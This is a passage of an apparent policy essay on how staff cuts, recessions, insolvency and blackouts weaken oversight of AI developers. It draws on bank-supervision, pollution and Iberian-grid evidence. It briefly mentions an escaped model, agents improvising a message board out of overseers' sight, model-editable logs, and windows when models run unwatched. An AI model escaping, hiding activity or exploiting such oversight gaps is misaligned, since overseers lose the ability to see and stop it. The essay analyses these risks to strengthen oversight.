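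Settling the argument would require comparing how quickly and how well CISA helped victims before and after the cuts, or comparing CISA with a similar agency that kept its staff. The second kind of comparison arose by accident among American bank supervisors in the 1980s. In October 2026 CISA set out a yearlong schedule for reviewing its own capabilities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*), but an outside audit would be more convincing.

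### CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models

CISA's main expertise is in networks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and would be the natural place to ask what an escaped model might do next.

In November 2025, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommended that the government make CAISI its centre of technical expertise on AI, put it in charge of coordinating AI risks across agencies, and fund it "sufficiently" for that role. The recommendations imply that CAISI had neither a clear lead role nor enough money at the time. The report also warned that developers' voluntary sharing of information was already running into difficulties and would probably become inadequate as developers had more to lose from openness. It recommended that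 officials prepare a plan for compulsory sharing and testing in case that happened.

CAISI's lack of authority may therefore be a bigger weakness than any shortage of staff. More evaluators would help it examine models it can already access, but would not help it inspect those of a developer that refused access. Voluntary access is still useful. Britain's AI Security Institute, which also lacks statutory powers, discovered one of Anthropic's incidents during its own testing. However, OpenAI did not name CAISI among its partners in the July response.

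CNAS also wanted AI companies to help update CISA's playbooks for incident response, and it recommended regular exercises involving government and industry. Partnership staff normally organise such work, but CISA has few of them left, and the 2027 budget request would cut stakeholder engagement further. According to Bhakta, CISA also has a new task, helping to build a classified system for judging which AI models are powerful enough to need government scrutiny. If a developer called the government now about an escaped model, CISA's operations centre would probably answer, but its staff might have to ask CAISI what the model could do, and neither agency could order a cloud provider to shut the model down.

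## How risk-taking changed when bank supervisors lost their staff in 1983

In September 1983, the office that supervised savings institutions in five southern US states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, Texas, and most of its supervisors resigned rather than move. The rules stayed the same, but for about two years hardly anyone inspected the institutions in person. They moved into riskier property lending, grew faster, and cost the public more when they failed. SB 53's rules could likewise stay in place with too few people to apply them.

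In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) treat the move as a natural experiment, a real event that changed conditions for one group but not for a similar one. The figures below come from their December 2018 draft, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, which reaches the same main conclusions.

### Two field agents for almost 500 institutions

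Savings and loan associations (S&Ls) took deposits and lent mainly to home buyers. In 1980 they held about half of all American mortgages. Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks oversaw them with two groups of staff. Examiners, who worked for a federal board in Washington, checked the accounts for technical rule violations but had no authority to question what a loan was worth. Supervisors, who worked for the regional bank, visited S&Ls, judged the quality of their loans and managers, and pressed their directors to correct problems.

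The Little Rock bank covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. It moved within months of getting approval and offered staff little help with relocating. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 left, including the chief. Only two of the eleven who stayed, Bill Churchill and Charles Brooks, worked in the field. They divided the district along the Red River and shared almost 500 S&Ls. Later in the decade, a supervisor normally had no more than three.

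Fewer examiners left their jobs, but the move disrupted their work too. Examinations per institution fell by 28% in the following year, while the national average held steady. Most of the examinations that still took place were visits of less than a day instead of several days. In the 1984 financial year, 43% of the district's examiners were trainees, about twice the national share. Rebuilding was slow, partly because the White House budget office ordered staff cuts at the end of 1983 and the bank needed an exemption to hire more examiners.

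At the beginning of 1986, the other eleven districts agreed to lend 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. Many S&Ls had gone two or three years without a full examination. Enforcement actions rose 76% from the previous year, and staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department.

### How the comparison works

S&Ls everywhere were taking more risk in the early 1980s, because laws passed in 1980 and 1982 had just allowed them to. They could now lend much more for commercial property, land development and construction, and invest a little in subsidiaries that did business closed to the S&Ls themselves. Kandrac and Schlusche added up these investments as a share of each S&L's assets. They then took the change in the five southern states and subtracted the change elsewhere, a method called difference-in-differences:

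effect = (after − before, in the district) − (after − before, elsewhere)

As a hypothetical example, if the risky share rose by six points in the district and one point elsewhere, the estimated effect of losing the supervisors would be five points. The subtraction removes anything that affected the whole country equally, such as the new laws. The method also removes permanent differences between S&Ls by comparing each one with its own past. Kandrac and Schlusche also adjusted for local conditions, including unemployment, incomes and the size of the oil industry. They studied only federally chartered S&Ls, about 170 of them in the district, because these all followed the same rules.

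The method works only if the two groups would have changed in parallel had the office stayed in Little Rock. They did change in parallel in the year before the move. The reason for the move also supports the comparison. Texas had wanted the office since the 1950s and got it once Arkansas lost influence in Congress, and a federal review found that the only main advantage was easier travel. Nobody had decided that the supervisors were unnecessary, and the bank's president had warned before the move that it needed to keep them. The 2025 cuts at CISA were deliberate policy, so a simple before-and-after comparison there would mix the effect of losing staff with the effects of everything else the administration changed.

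### Riskier loans and healthier-looking accounts

The district's S&Ls started with about 10% of their assets in risky investments. Up to mid-1985, that share rose by an average of about 5 percentage points more than elsewhere, or 3.3 points after all the adjustments. By the end of that year, the gap was over 7 points. The district's S&Ls also grew 15% to 21% more than others over roughly two years. Most S&Ls had little capital to absorb losses, so even a modest number of bad loans could make them insolvent.

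The published accounts of the district's S&Ls suggested that they were getting safer. Their reported capital rose slightly as a share of assets compared with other districts. But the increase came from items such as goodwill and deferred losses, and without those items their capital fell by about one percentage point of assets.

This is probably the finding that matters most for SB 53, which relies largely on documents that developers write about themselves. If officials can check that a risk assessment arrived on time but can't visit the company or question the assessment's conclusions, they are in much the same position as the S&L examiners.

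The evidence on failures is less direct. An S&L officially fails when the authorities close or rescue it, so a district without supervisors may record fewer failures because nobody is closing them. Kandrac and Schlusche therefore used other districts to estimate how much each kind of risk raised the chance of failure, and applied the result to the extra risk in the five states. They estimate the odds of failure rose by 30%, which adds about 5 percentage points to a normal failure rate of 26%.

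They estimate that there were roughly 24 extra failures, costing the federal insurance fund about $5.4 billion. The figure of 24 may be too high, because five per cent of 170 institutions is eight or nine. Getting to 24 seems to require applying the five per cent estimate to all of the district's almost 500 S&Ls, including the state-chartered majority, whose lending they did not study.

Failures in the district also cost the insurance fund more than failures elsewhere, by about 30 percentage points of assets after adjustments. Buyers took over fewer of the failed S&Ls' assets, which left the fund with more of the bad ones. The authorities were also slower to close S&Ls that had run out of money. Failed S&Ls in the district had about three times the odds of having been below the legal minimum for capital a year before they failed, compared with failed S&Ls elsewhere.

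### Was it the oil?

Oil is the most obvious alternative explanation, since Texas and Louisiana depended on it and its price was falling. Kandrac and Schlusche therefore compared Arkansas with Missouri, a nearby state in another district with equally little oil, and still found an effect of about 5 points. Texan S&Ls also reacted no more strongly than S&Ls in the rest of the district. Commercial banks in the same five states could make the same kinds of loan but had different supervisors, and they barely changed their lending. The comparison with commercial banks is the most persuasive of the three, because a local property boom should have tempted those banks as well.

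In a conference discussion of the draft, Manela (2018) called the evidence convincing but wanted comparisons over smaller areas, ideally near the district's borders. He also suggested using state-chartered S&Ls as the comparison group, but that probably would not have worked because most of them had federal deposit insurance and so lost the same supervisors. His objection that the failure results lack a proper before-and-after comparison is harder to answer.

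Manela also asked whether the effect came mainly from managers who already faced ruin. Kandrac and Schlusche found no difference in the effect between S&Ls with more and less capital, which counts against that explanation. But the average S&L was losing money in 1982, so they had few really healthy ones to study.

The extra risk-taking stopped growing when the borrowed staff arrived in early 1986. This is consistent with the staff shortage having caused it, but oil prices collapsed in the same months and would have discouraged property lending in Texas anyway.

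A separate study makes it less likely that the result was peculiar to one office move. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021) found that after a US bank regulator closed field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks in the same place at the same time.

Supervision also has drawbacks. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, studied American banks that alternated between federal examiners and more lenient state examiners. The timing of the 2008 crisis determined which kind a bank had when it hit. Banks with stricter examiners admitted their losses sooner, and the authorities closed the unviable ones about a year faster and at lower cost. But these banks also lent less, even in categories where few borrowers defaulted. A strict AI inspector would presumably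 also delay some harmless models.

### Soot, share sales and workplace injuries

Power stations can change their emissions in a day, whereas S&Ls took months to change their lending. During the government shutdown of 2018–19, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) kept fewer than 1,000 of its more than 14,000 staff at work and sent the rest home for 30 days. Zhang, Li and Khanna (2025), in *Monitoring and Enforcement and Environmental Compliance*, found that coal-fired power stations emitted more soot while the inspectors were away, because they temporarily ran their pollution controls less. Emissions of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides did not detectably increase. Instruments measure these gases continuously, so a plant that exceeded its limits would have left a record even with the inspectors away.

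The shutdown affected every plant at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. An earlier draft, *Firm Behavior under Unanticipated Change in Regulation* (Zhang, Li and Khanna, 2020), compared emissions from 204 plants with emissions from the same plants in the previous five winters. It estimated soot from satellite readings of haze within three kilometres of each plant, and found an increase of about 15%. Some of the haze could have come from other sources, although the draft adjusts for weather. The lack of any change in the gases is a useful but imperfect check, because instruments at the plants measured the gases and satellites measured the haze.

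Zhang recommends more continuous monitoring, according to Penn State's *Power plants may emit more pollution during government shutdowns*. The AI equivalent would be automatic logs of what a model does, which officials could examine when they returned to work. The logs would help only if neither the company nor the model could edit them.

In March 2020, the EPA announced that it did not expect to penalise companies that missed routine monitoring and reporting because of COVID-19. *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic* (Persico and Johnson, 2020) compared American counties with many industrial sites that report toxic emissions against counties with few. The published version, *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, estimates that pollution increased by 11.8% in the counties with more sites, relative to the others. This study deserves less weight than the shutdown study,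 because the pandemic changed so much else that spring and may have affected industrial counties differently. Persico and Johnson did adjust for stay-at-home orders and how far people travelled.

The policy also reduced the evidence about its own effects. *More Permission to Pollute*, by EDGI, a group that tracks US environmental data, found that companies carried out 40% fewer smokestack tests in March and April 2020 than a year earlier. Recorded serious air pollution violations fell, but companies no longer had to report the data that would have revealed violations. A fall in reported AI incidents during a crisis would be just as hard to interpret.

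During the same shutdown, most of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) staff were at home, and company insiders made unusually high profits from trading their own companies' shares, as Bens reports in *Do Corporate Insiders Respond to Variation in SEC Scrutiny?*, a summary of work with three colleagues. The average profit per trade was 0.016% of the company's market value, compared with 0.011% in normal periods, according to the University of New Hampshire's *Expert Available to Comment on Market Fairness During Government Shutdown*. American insiders also did better than insiders in Canada and other countries where regulators stayed open.

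The SEC did not catch up after the shutdown. It brought fewer enforcement actions over trades made during the shutdown than over earlier ones, and it sent no extra letters querying companies' accounts. This weakens the earlier argument about penalty cases. A case can start two months late and still end in a fine, but an office returning to a backlog may never start it.

A randomised trial of workplace safety inspections found a much smaller effect. Between 2001 and 2010, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration used a lottery to choose which of 13,251 hazardous workplaces to inspect. According to the research funder Arnold Ventures, the chosen workplaces had 3% fewer serious injuries than the others over the inspection year and the next three, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07).

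The trial measured the effect of one more inspection while inspectors were still active, whereas in 1983 nearly all supervision stopped. Losing some inspections may therefore matter little as long as companies still expect that an inspector could turn up. If so, an agency that loses a third of its staff could keep most of its deterrent effect, provided it still makes some unannounced visits.

### Recessions and the people who enforce rules

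Recessions usually give regulators and courts more work and less money, because companies fail, creditors sue, and managers have more reason to cut corners while tax revenue falls. Regulators funded by industry fees don't depend on taxes, but their income also falls if the industry shrinks. New Orleans' public defenders, who relied on traffic fines, had an extreme version of the same problem.

Correia and colleagues note that bank supervisors were short of resources at the height of the 2008 crisis and had to concentrate on banks they had already identified as troubled. A bank that happened to get a lenient examiner early therefore tended to escape close attention for the rest of the crisis. A regulator short of AI evaluators would probably also concentrate on the developers it had already identified as risky. That is reasonable if it already knows which developers are the riskiest, but a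 developer that had hidden its problems before the crisis would benefit.

Backlogs can build up quickly even without a budget cut. American states must inspect nursing homes at least every 15 months, according to *States' Backlogs of Standard Surveys of Nursing Homes Grew Substantially*, a report by the US health department's inspector general. By May 2021, just over a year into the pandemic, at least half the homes in 43 states had gone 16 months or more without a standard inspection. Fierce Healthcare reported that the figure in Connecticut was 96%. Because the pandemic caused this backlog, the figures are a guide to how fast inspections fall behind, but not to how much funding is lost in a recession.

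California is particularly vulnerable because it relies heavily on income tax from high earners, whose incomes rise and fall with the stock market. A crash in technology shares could reduce the budgets of the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General just as AI developers were cutting their own safety teams. This would be a common-cause failure, and a backup state office would not help because it would depend on the same budget.

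### An AI developer running out of money

The S&L study cannot show how a frontier AI developer would behave in financial trouble, so the rest of this argument is inferred from how companies and insolvency usually work.

Safety staff are easy to cut because they bring in little money directly. A company might first cut people who work on long-term research, and it could probably survive without them for a year. Cutting the people who review alerts at night would do damage much sooner, because the state never hears of an incident that the developer has missed. But a company that depends on business customers has good commercial reasons to avoid a public disaster, so some developers might protect this work.

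The incentive gets worse as a company approaches bankruptcy. Suppose an S&L's debts equal its assets, so its owners have nothing left to lose, and it can make a bet with an even chance of gaining $30 million or losing $50 million. On average the bet loses $10 million. Taking it is still in the owners' interest, because they keep the gain if it succeeds and the deposit insurer covers the loss if it fails. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. A nearly bankrupt developer would have a similar reason to release a model after too little testing, because the company would survive if the model sold well and was going to fail anyway if it caused a disaster.

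SB 53 might also apply less strictly to a developer in decline. If the developer's annual revenue fell below $500 million, the framework duty and the act's penalties would eventually stop applying to it, even if it still had a dangerous model. The threshold protects small companies from expensive paperwork.

If the company went bankrupt, somebody would have to look after the model weights. They could be its most valuable asset, so creditors would want to sell them to the highest bidder, who might have much weaker security or want to remove the model's safeguards. Unlike a factory, weights can be copied, so a departing employee or an unsuccessful bidder who had inspected them could keep a copy. The weights might also sit with a cloud provider that the company had stopped paying, with nobody left to manage access to them.

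A bankruptcy court could restrict who sees the weights and impose conditions on a sale, but the judge would need someone to explain the risk, and the people best able to do so might already have left. SB 53 applies to companies that train frontier models, so it might not cover the buyer, though it might if the buyer fine-tuned the model extensively.

American banks have a much better arrangement. Supervisors usually decide when to close a failing bank, and another bank typically takes over its deposits. SB 53 gives no official a comparable role. A modest start would be to require large developers to name a custodian for their weights and set aside enough money for a few months of secure storage.

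### Liability when the defendant cannot pay

Liability law is supposed to encourage companies to be careful by making them pay for the harm they cause. It works less well when a company could cause more harm than it could pay for, which economists call the judgment-proof problem.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and its developer could pay at most $5 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected bill is only $50 million. Spending $200 million to remove the risk would be an excellent investment for society but a poor one for the company. If a market crash then reduced what the developer could pay to $500 million, its expected bill would fall to $5 million. The developer would have a tenth of the incentive to make the model safer, even though the model would be as dangerous as before.

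Victims would also have to compete with the company's other creditors, and investors generally lose no more than they put in. Compulsory insurance could help, since an insurer that expects to pay has a reason to check the developer's precautions, but insurers may refuse to cover losses this large. Governments could instead make developers hold money in reserve, as banks must. Judging by the S&Ls' accounting, someone would then need to verify that developers actually held the money they reported.

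Some legal remedies work even against a company that could not pay for the harm it caused. A court can order a bankrupt company to turn off a model, and almost any frontier developer could pay SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million. Officials can also enforce safety rules before anyone is hurt, but that requires inspectors, who may have lost their jobs in a recession.

### Are AI developers enough like banks?

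S&Ls and AI developers are most alike in that other people can bear the losses from their risks. An S&L's owners kept the profits from risky lending, while the insurance fund covered much of the damage. Because deposits were insured, savers had little reason to withdraw their money from a reckless institution. AI customers have no such insurance and may leave a developer whose models work badly. But the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack or engineered disease might never have been customers, so they could not pressure the developer by leaving.

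Frontier AI developers are also fewer and better known than the almost 500 S&Ls across five states, which could easily escape notice. Journalists, researchers and competitors watch every major AI release, and their scrutiny should replace some of the work of missing inspectors, though much less for models that a company uses only internally. For example, OpenAI's agents were improvising a message board in May 2026, and outsiders learned of it only after the July intrusion.

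Risk is harder to measure in an AI company than in an S&L. Kandrac and Schlusche could use the share of assets in construction loans, which every S&L had to report in the same way. An AI developer's equivalent might be the hours it spends testing a model before release or the number of people watching its alerts. If regulators routinely collected such figures, researchers could at least detect a change after the next shutdown or round of layoffs.

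Most AI developers have never had the kind of supervision that the S&Ls lost. No California official regularly visits them to judge their managers and ask for changes, so there is less supervision to lose, and some of the behaviour that appeared in Texas after 1983 may already be normal among AI developers. Replacing lost staff would also be harder. The Dallas office recovered partly because it could borrow trained supervisors from eleven other districts. A state that lost its few AI specialists would have to look for replacements in a small field where the developers are the main employers.

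## The 2025 Iberian blackout and how failures spread between networks

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all grid power at 12:33 Spanish time, and Madrid did not have full power again until after midnight. Mobile phone networks kept working for a few hours, then failed as their batteries ran down. A blackout ends much sooner than a loss of staff like the one in Texas in 1983, but it can cut power to a regulator, its phones and the computers running an AI system at the same moment, so it matters which stops working first.

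### How the grid collapsed

ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, blames the 2025 Iberian blackout on excessive voltage, which had never caused a blackout in Europe before. Voltage is roughly the pressure that drives current along a line, and it tends to rise when lines carry little power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) attributes the blackout to several weaknesses that added up, rather than to a single root cause.

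Power flows across Europe swung back and forth in two episodes, the first starting at 12:03. Spanish operators damped the swings by cutting exports to France and switching 11 more lines into service, according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026). These measures left the lines carrying less power, so the voltage rose.

At 12:32:57, Spain lost 355 megawatts (MW) of wind and solar generation near Granada. These plants had been holding the voltage down, so it rose further. Power plants disconnect themselves when the voltage gets high enough to damage their equipment. At 12:33:16, another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz, followed one second later by 928 MW across five provinces. Each disconnection protected one plant but raised the voltage for the others. By 12:33:21 the ordinary lines to France and Morocco had disconnected, and by 12:33:30, 33 seconds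 after the first loss, the whole system had lost power.

Spain had safeguards against high voltage, but most of them were too slow or not in use. Operators can lower the voltage with shunt reactors, which they switch on by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was on, and there was no time to add the rest. Wind and solar farms had been technically able to regulate voltage for years, but Spanish rules neither required nor allowed it, according to the government's inquiry, La Moncloa's *Informe no confidencial Comite de analisis 28A*.

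The automatic defence plan did start, disconnecting pumps and then customers in steps as the grid ran short of power. That is the right response to a shortage, but it doesn't reduce high voltage and can raise it further. An automatic shutdown for AI systems could fail in the same way if its designers planned for a different kind of incident.

The collapse mostly stopped at the borders of Spain and Portugal. Only a small part of France lost power, and only briefly. The Balearic Islands lost the 96.5 MW they were getting from the mainland, but local power stations replaced it and nobody there was cut off. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) notes that disturbances in frequency, the rate at which the current alternates, spread across the continent, while the voltage problems largely stayed in Spain and Portugal.

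### Restarting the grid

Most power stations need electricity to start, so Spanish operators began restoring the grid with lines from France and Morocco and with hydroelectric plants that can start on their own. They built separate "islands" of working grid around these, gradually added gas plants and customers, and joined the islands once they were stable.

Nuclear plants had priority over most customers because they need power for cooling even when shut down, as Fukushima showed in 2011. All had a secure outside supply by 14:46. The southern island, however, lost its Moroccan supply at 14:34 and had to be restarted.

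Red Eléctrica (2026), Spain's grid operator, counts more than 7,000 remote switching operations during the restart. Each one needed a working data link between a control room and a substation, so restoring power depended on communications.

### Phones and emergency calls

Portugal's phone networks fared worse than Spain's. In *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, Kehoe (2025) used signal data from phones to measure how many had no service at all. The table shows his figures alongside La Moncloa's record of the restart.

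| Time since the collapse | Electricity | Mobile phones in Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| 11 minutes | First line from France is live again | Masts run on batteries and generators |
| 2 hours | Spain's nuclear plants are about to confirm outside supply | More than 10% of users have no service |
| 4 hours | Spain is still running separate islands | More than 90% of DIGI's users have no service |
| 6 hours | First line from Spain to Portugal is live | MEO nears its peak of just over 16% |
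| 8 hours | Spain's main islands have joined up | Almost 70% of Vodafone's users have no service |
| 12 hours | All of Madrid has power | Vodafone's figure falls below 5% |
| 18 hours | Spain has restored 99.95% of supply | DIGI's network is still largely out |

The four operators faced the same blackout, so the gap between 16% and more than 90% comes mostly from how they had prepared. MEO had large batteries at many sites. DIGI had small ones, and its network stayed down for more than a day, which makes Kehoe suspect that its central equipment in Lisbon failed too. According to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*, batteries at Portuguese masts last between two and eight hours, and only critical sites have generators.

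These figures probably understate the disruption, because someone with a signal could still have struggled to make a call. Home internet failed immediately, so people switched to their phones, and the extra traffic slowed the mobile networks just as operators were turning off 5G to save power.

Whether callers could reach 112, the European emergency number, depended on where they were. Lusa (2025) reported that the Portuguese regulator Anacom found access was "severely restricted" on fixed lines but worked wherever at least one mobile network was up. Madrid's 112 centre stayed open and had handled 5,872 cases by ten the next morning, according to Comunidad de Madrid's *Díaz Ayuso anuncia que ayer y hoy no computarán para las gestiones* (2025). That figure doesn't measure how many callers failed to get through.

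The Canary Islands have their own electricity system and never lost power, but people there could not reach the emergency number 112 normally for three hours, according to La Voz de Lanzarote's *The Canary Islands activated the regional emergency last night* (2025). The islands' phone services relied on the mainland. An AI regulator could have the same problem without knowing it if its email or reporting website is hosted in a city that loses power.

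### Governments and data centres

According to Portugal Resident's *Future power blackouts*, the outage disrupted communications among Portugal's emergency services, authorities and civil protection staff, and the government ordered a study on urgently replacing SIRESP, the state's emergency radio network. António Leitão Amaro, the minister for the presidency, acknowledged that there had been no action plan for serious crises. Euronews (2026) reported that the government set up an operations centre in November 2025.

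Legal deadlines turned out to be easy to extend. The day after the blackout, the president of the Madrid region announced that 28 and 29 April would not count towards administrative deadlines. Portugal's Administração Eleitoral, which runs elections, gave prisoners and hospital patients an extra day to register for early voting. California's SB 53 has no rule for extending its reporting deadlines during an outage, but these cases suggest that officials can improvise an extension quickly.

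The evidence on data centres is thin. Traffic at DE-CIX, an exchange in Madrid where networks pass traffic to each other, fell 57%, from 588 to 252 gigabits per second, according to Mercado Negro's *Estas son las cifras que dejó el apagón eléctrico*, citing El País. Since some traffic continued, the exchange and at least some of the networks and data centres behind it must have had working backup power. Much of the missing traffic was probably from homes and offices whose routers had lost power.

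### Four kinds of dependency

The standard way to classify such links comes from Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*. They distinguish four kinds:

- Physical: one system needs something the other produces, as a phone mast needs electricity.
- Cyber: one system needs information that the other carries. Spain's grid operator needed data links to switch its substations, and the Canary Islands needed phone equipment on the mainland.
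- Geographic: the systems are close enough for one local event to damage them all, as the 2005 flood did to the police, jail and courts of New Orleans.
- Logical: any other link, such as a law, a market or a human decision. The rules that stopped Spanish solar farms from regulating voltage belong here.

The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) points out that most analyses concentrate on physical and cyber links and pay less attention to logical ones. This is a serious gap for AI safety measures. For example, SB 53's penalties depend on one office choosing to sue, and a map of cables and substations would not show that dependence.

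### A model of two networks that need each other

Physicists have tried to work out how much damage linked systems can take. The best-known model comes from *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009). It has two networks of equal size, which could represent power stations and the computers that control them. Random links join the nodes within each network, with an average of *k* links per node. Every node has one partner in the other network, and neither works without the other. A node must also be able to reach the main connected part of its own network to work.

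Suppose an accident destroys some of the power stations and leaves a fraction *p* of them. Their partner computers fail as well. Then the damage spreads in rounds:

1. Some surviving power stations have lost their connection to the main grid. They fail, and so do their partner computers.
2. The computer network now has more gaps. Its links run differently from the grid's, so a different set of nodes gets cut off. They fail and take their power stations with them.
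3. The grid has new gaps, which cut off more power stations, and so on until a round does no further damage.

If *S* is the fraction of nodes still working at the end, a single network obeys

*S* = *p* (1 − e^(−*kS*))

and the coupled pair obeys

*S* = *p* (1 − e^(−*kS*))²

The term e^(−*kS*) is the chance that none of a node's links leads to the main connected part, so the bracket is the chance that at least one does. The bracket is squared for the pair because a node and its partner both need such a link.

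When *p* is too small, the only solution is *S* = 0 and everything fails. This happens below *p* = 1/*k* for a single network and below *p* = 2.4554/*k* for the coupled pair. With *k* = 4, the thresholds are 25% and 61%, so a single network can lose almost three quarters of its nodes and keep a connected core, while the coupled pair breaks up after losing about 39%.

We can check this against another of the paper's results, that the pair keeps 1.2564/*k* of its nodes just above the threshold, or 31.4% here. Putting *S* = 0.314 into the right-hand side gives e^(−1.256) = 0.285, then (1 − 0.285)² = 0.512, and finally 0.614 × 0.512 = 0.314, which matches the starting value. Buldyrev and colleagues' simulations also agreed closely with the theory.

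The next table shows the round-by-round results of their equations for two pairs of very large networks with *k* = 4. One pair starts with 65% of its nodes, just above the threshold, and the other with 60%, just below it.

| Round | Still working, from 65% | Still working, from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 65% | 60% |
| 1 | 59% | 53% |
| 2 | 51% | 43% |
| 3 | 48% | 39% |
| 4 | 47% | 36% |
| 8 | 46% | 30% |
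| 12 | 46% | 22% |
| 14 | 46% | 11% |
| 15 | 46% | 0% |

A difference of five points at the start determines whether the system keeps nearly half its nodes or none. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes this contrast more generally, with a single network failing gradually as the damage grows and a coupled one collapsing abruptly. In the second column, the losses shrink to about 1.4 points in round 8, when an observer might think the worst was over, and then grow again until no nodes are left.

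### When more connections help

This model misrepresents how electricity flows. When a line fails, its power shifts at once onto parallel routes, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) raise this objection in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* and add that such models also ignore the purpose of the communications network. It lets control-centre operators see an overloaded line and cut supply or demand before the line fails.

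They tested this on a computer model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes. They knocked out 5% of the nodes at random, varied how many grid nodes had a communications link, and measured the chance that the grid could still supply at least half the demand. They tried three versions:

- The communications have reliable batteries and keep working when the power fails.
- The communications fail in proportion to the local power loss. If half the local demand goes, the node there has a 50% chance of failing.
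- A power node stops as soon as its communications link fails.

In the first two versions, every extra link made the grid sturdier. Extra links did harm only in the third, which Korkali and colleagues consider far from normal engineering practice. When they ran a model like Buldyrev's on the same grid, the grid was sturdiest with no links.

*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) found that, in its model, some connection between two networks cut the chance of a large cascade by 70% because each could take some of the other's load, but too much connection made cascades worse. Korkali and colleagues did not find that an intermediate amount was best, so the best amount seems to depend on the model. A node's ability to keep working when its partner fails probably matters more than the amount of connection. Kansas's shared court system likewise did both harm and good in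 the 2023 cyberattack.

### Which model fits Iberia?

Neither model describes the 33 seconds in which the grid collapsed. Buldyrev's cascade requires failures to pass back and forth between the networks, but the grid fell while the phones were still working. Korkali's calculations use a simplified picture of power flow that leaves out voltage, which was the main problem in Spain. A control centre would also have had only 19 seconds to respond between the first loss and the second, and one second before the third.

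The afternoon of the blackout looks much more like Korkali's second version. Failures spread only from the grid to the phone network, at a speed that depended on how long the batteries lasted. The loss of phone masts could hardly damage the grid further, because it was already down.

The feedback loop in Buldyrev's model could have occurred during the restart. If the data links to substations had failed before the power came back, crews would have had to drive out and work the switches by hand, which would have delayed the return of power to the phone masts. Grid operators usually give these links their own backup power, which may be why this didn't happen on a large scale. ENTSO-E's restoration recommendations still list communication as something to improve.

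The lines to France and Morocco also support Korkali's side of the argument. They disconnected fast enough to protect those countries' grids, and within about half an hour both were feeding power back in. An AI oversight body could similarly aim to work closely with other agencies in normal times and still be able to work alone if one of them fails.

### Which stops first, the AI system or its overseers?

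The argument from here on is inference, because no AI incident is known to have coincided with the blackout. The table compares how long different sites can run without the grid. The Spanish figures come from a decree that the government planned to approve by the end of 2026, as described in Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Óscar López anuncia que el Gobierno obligará a mantener la cobertura móvil* (2026). The entry for data centres reflects general industry practice and was not measured in Iberia.

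| Site | Backup power |
|---|---|
| Home router, or office without a generator | None |
| Mobile masts in Portugal in 2025 | 2–8 hours |
| Mobile masts under Spain's planned rules | 4 hours, covering 75% of people after three years |
| Regional network centres under the same rules | 12 hours |
| National network control centres under the same rules | 24 hours |
| Large data centre | Batteries for minutes, then usually diesel for a day or more |

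These figures suggest that overseers would lose communications before the models they oversee lost power. Eight hours into the blackout, a model in a data centre with diesel generators would still have been running, while most Vodafone and DIGI customers in Portugal had no signal. An official at home with one of those phones could not have received an incident report or given an order. Some computers used only for training may have less backup power, because a training run can resume from a saved copy, but a model that customers rely on is likely to be well protected.

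Backup power varies too much among public offices to give one figure. A ministry may have a generator, while an agency in a rented office block may have no backup at all. A working group of Portugal's parliament wants at least 72 hours of backup power for critical infrastructure, including hospitals, care homes and emergency services, according to Lisboeta News' *Blackout* (2026). An office that reads AI incident reports may well not count as critical infrastructure.

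Spain's decree would protect the connections of centres that answer 112 emergency calls, and covers data centres with more than half a million users or €50 million in revenue. These post-blackout rules could therefore make AI systems more resilient without doing the same for the people who supervise them. Four hours of mobile coverage would have run out at about 16:30, when most of Spain was still without power.

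### Would a large enough shock stop the AI too?

One reassuring argument is that a shock big enough to disable oversight would also stop much of the AI. Advanced models need working networks and large amounts of electricity and cooling, while a regulator can get by with a few laptops and phones. So if nobody in a country can issue a shutdown order, its data centres have probably stopped running too.

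Duration is the first problem with this. Suppose the overseers can work for *O* hours without the grid, the AI system can run for *A* hours, and the blackout lasts *D* hours. If both *D* and *A* are longer than *O*, the AI runs without oversight for

min(*D*, *A*) − *O* hours

If *O* = 4 and *A* = 48, for example, a three-hour blackout leaves no gap in oversight, but a 12-hour one like Iberia's leaves a gap of eight hours. In a 100-hour blackout, the AI eventually stops, consistent with the argument, but only after 44 hours without oversight. If the overseers had 24 hours of backup, the 12-hour blackout would leave no gap and the 100-hour one would leave a gap of 24 hours.

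Refuelling makes the problem worse in the longest outages. A data centre with a good supply contract can keep its generators running as long as fuel deliveries continue. Portugal's parliamentary working group has asked for tested arrangements for refuelling generators at critical sites (Lusa, 2026), which suggests that public bodies did not have reliable ones.

Where a model and its overseers are located matters at least as much. People in Lisbon can use a model that runs in Ireland or Virginia, so a blackout in Portugal could leave the Portuguese authorities without phone service while the model kept serving the rest of the world. A blackout that hits only the data centre is fairly harmless, because it stops the model and its overseers can keep working. The worst case is probably a model monitored from a different site, because if only that site loses power, the model keeps running with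 nobody watching it.

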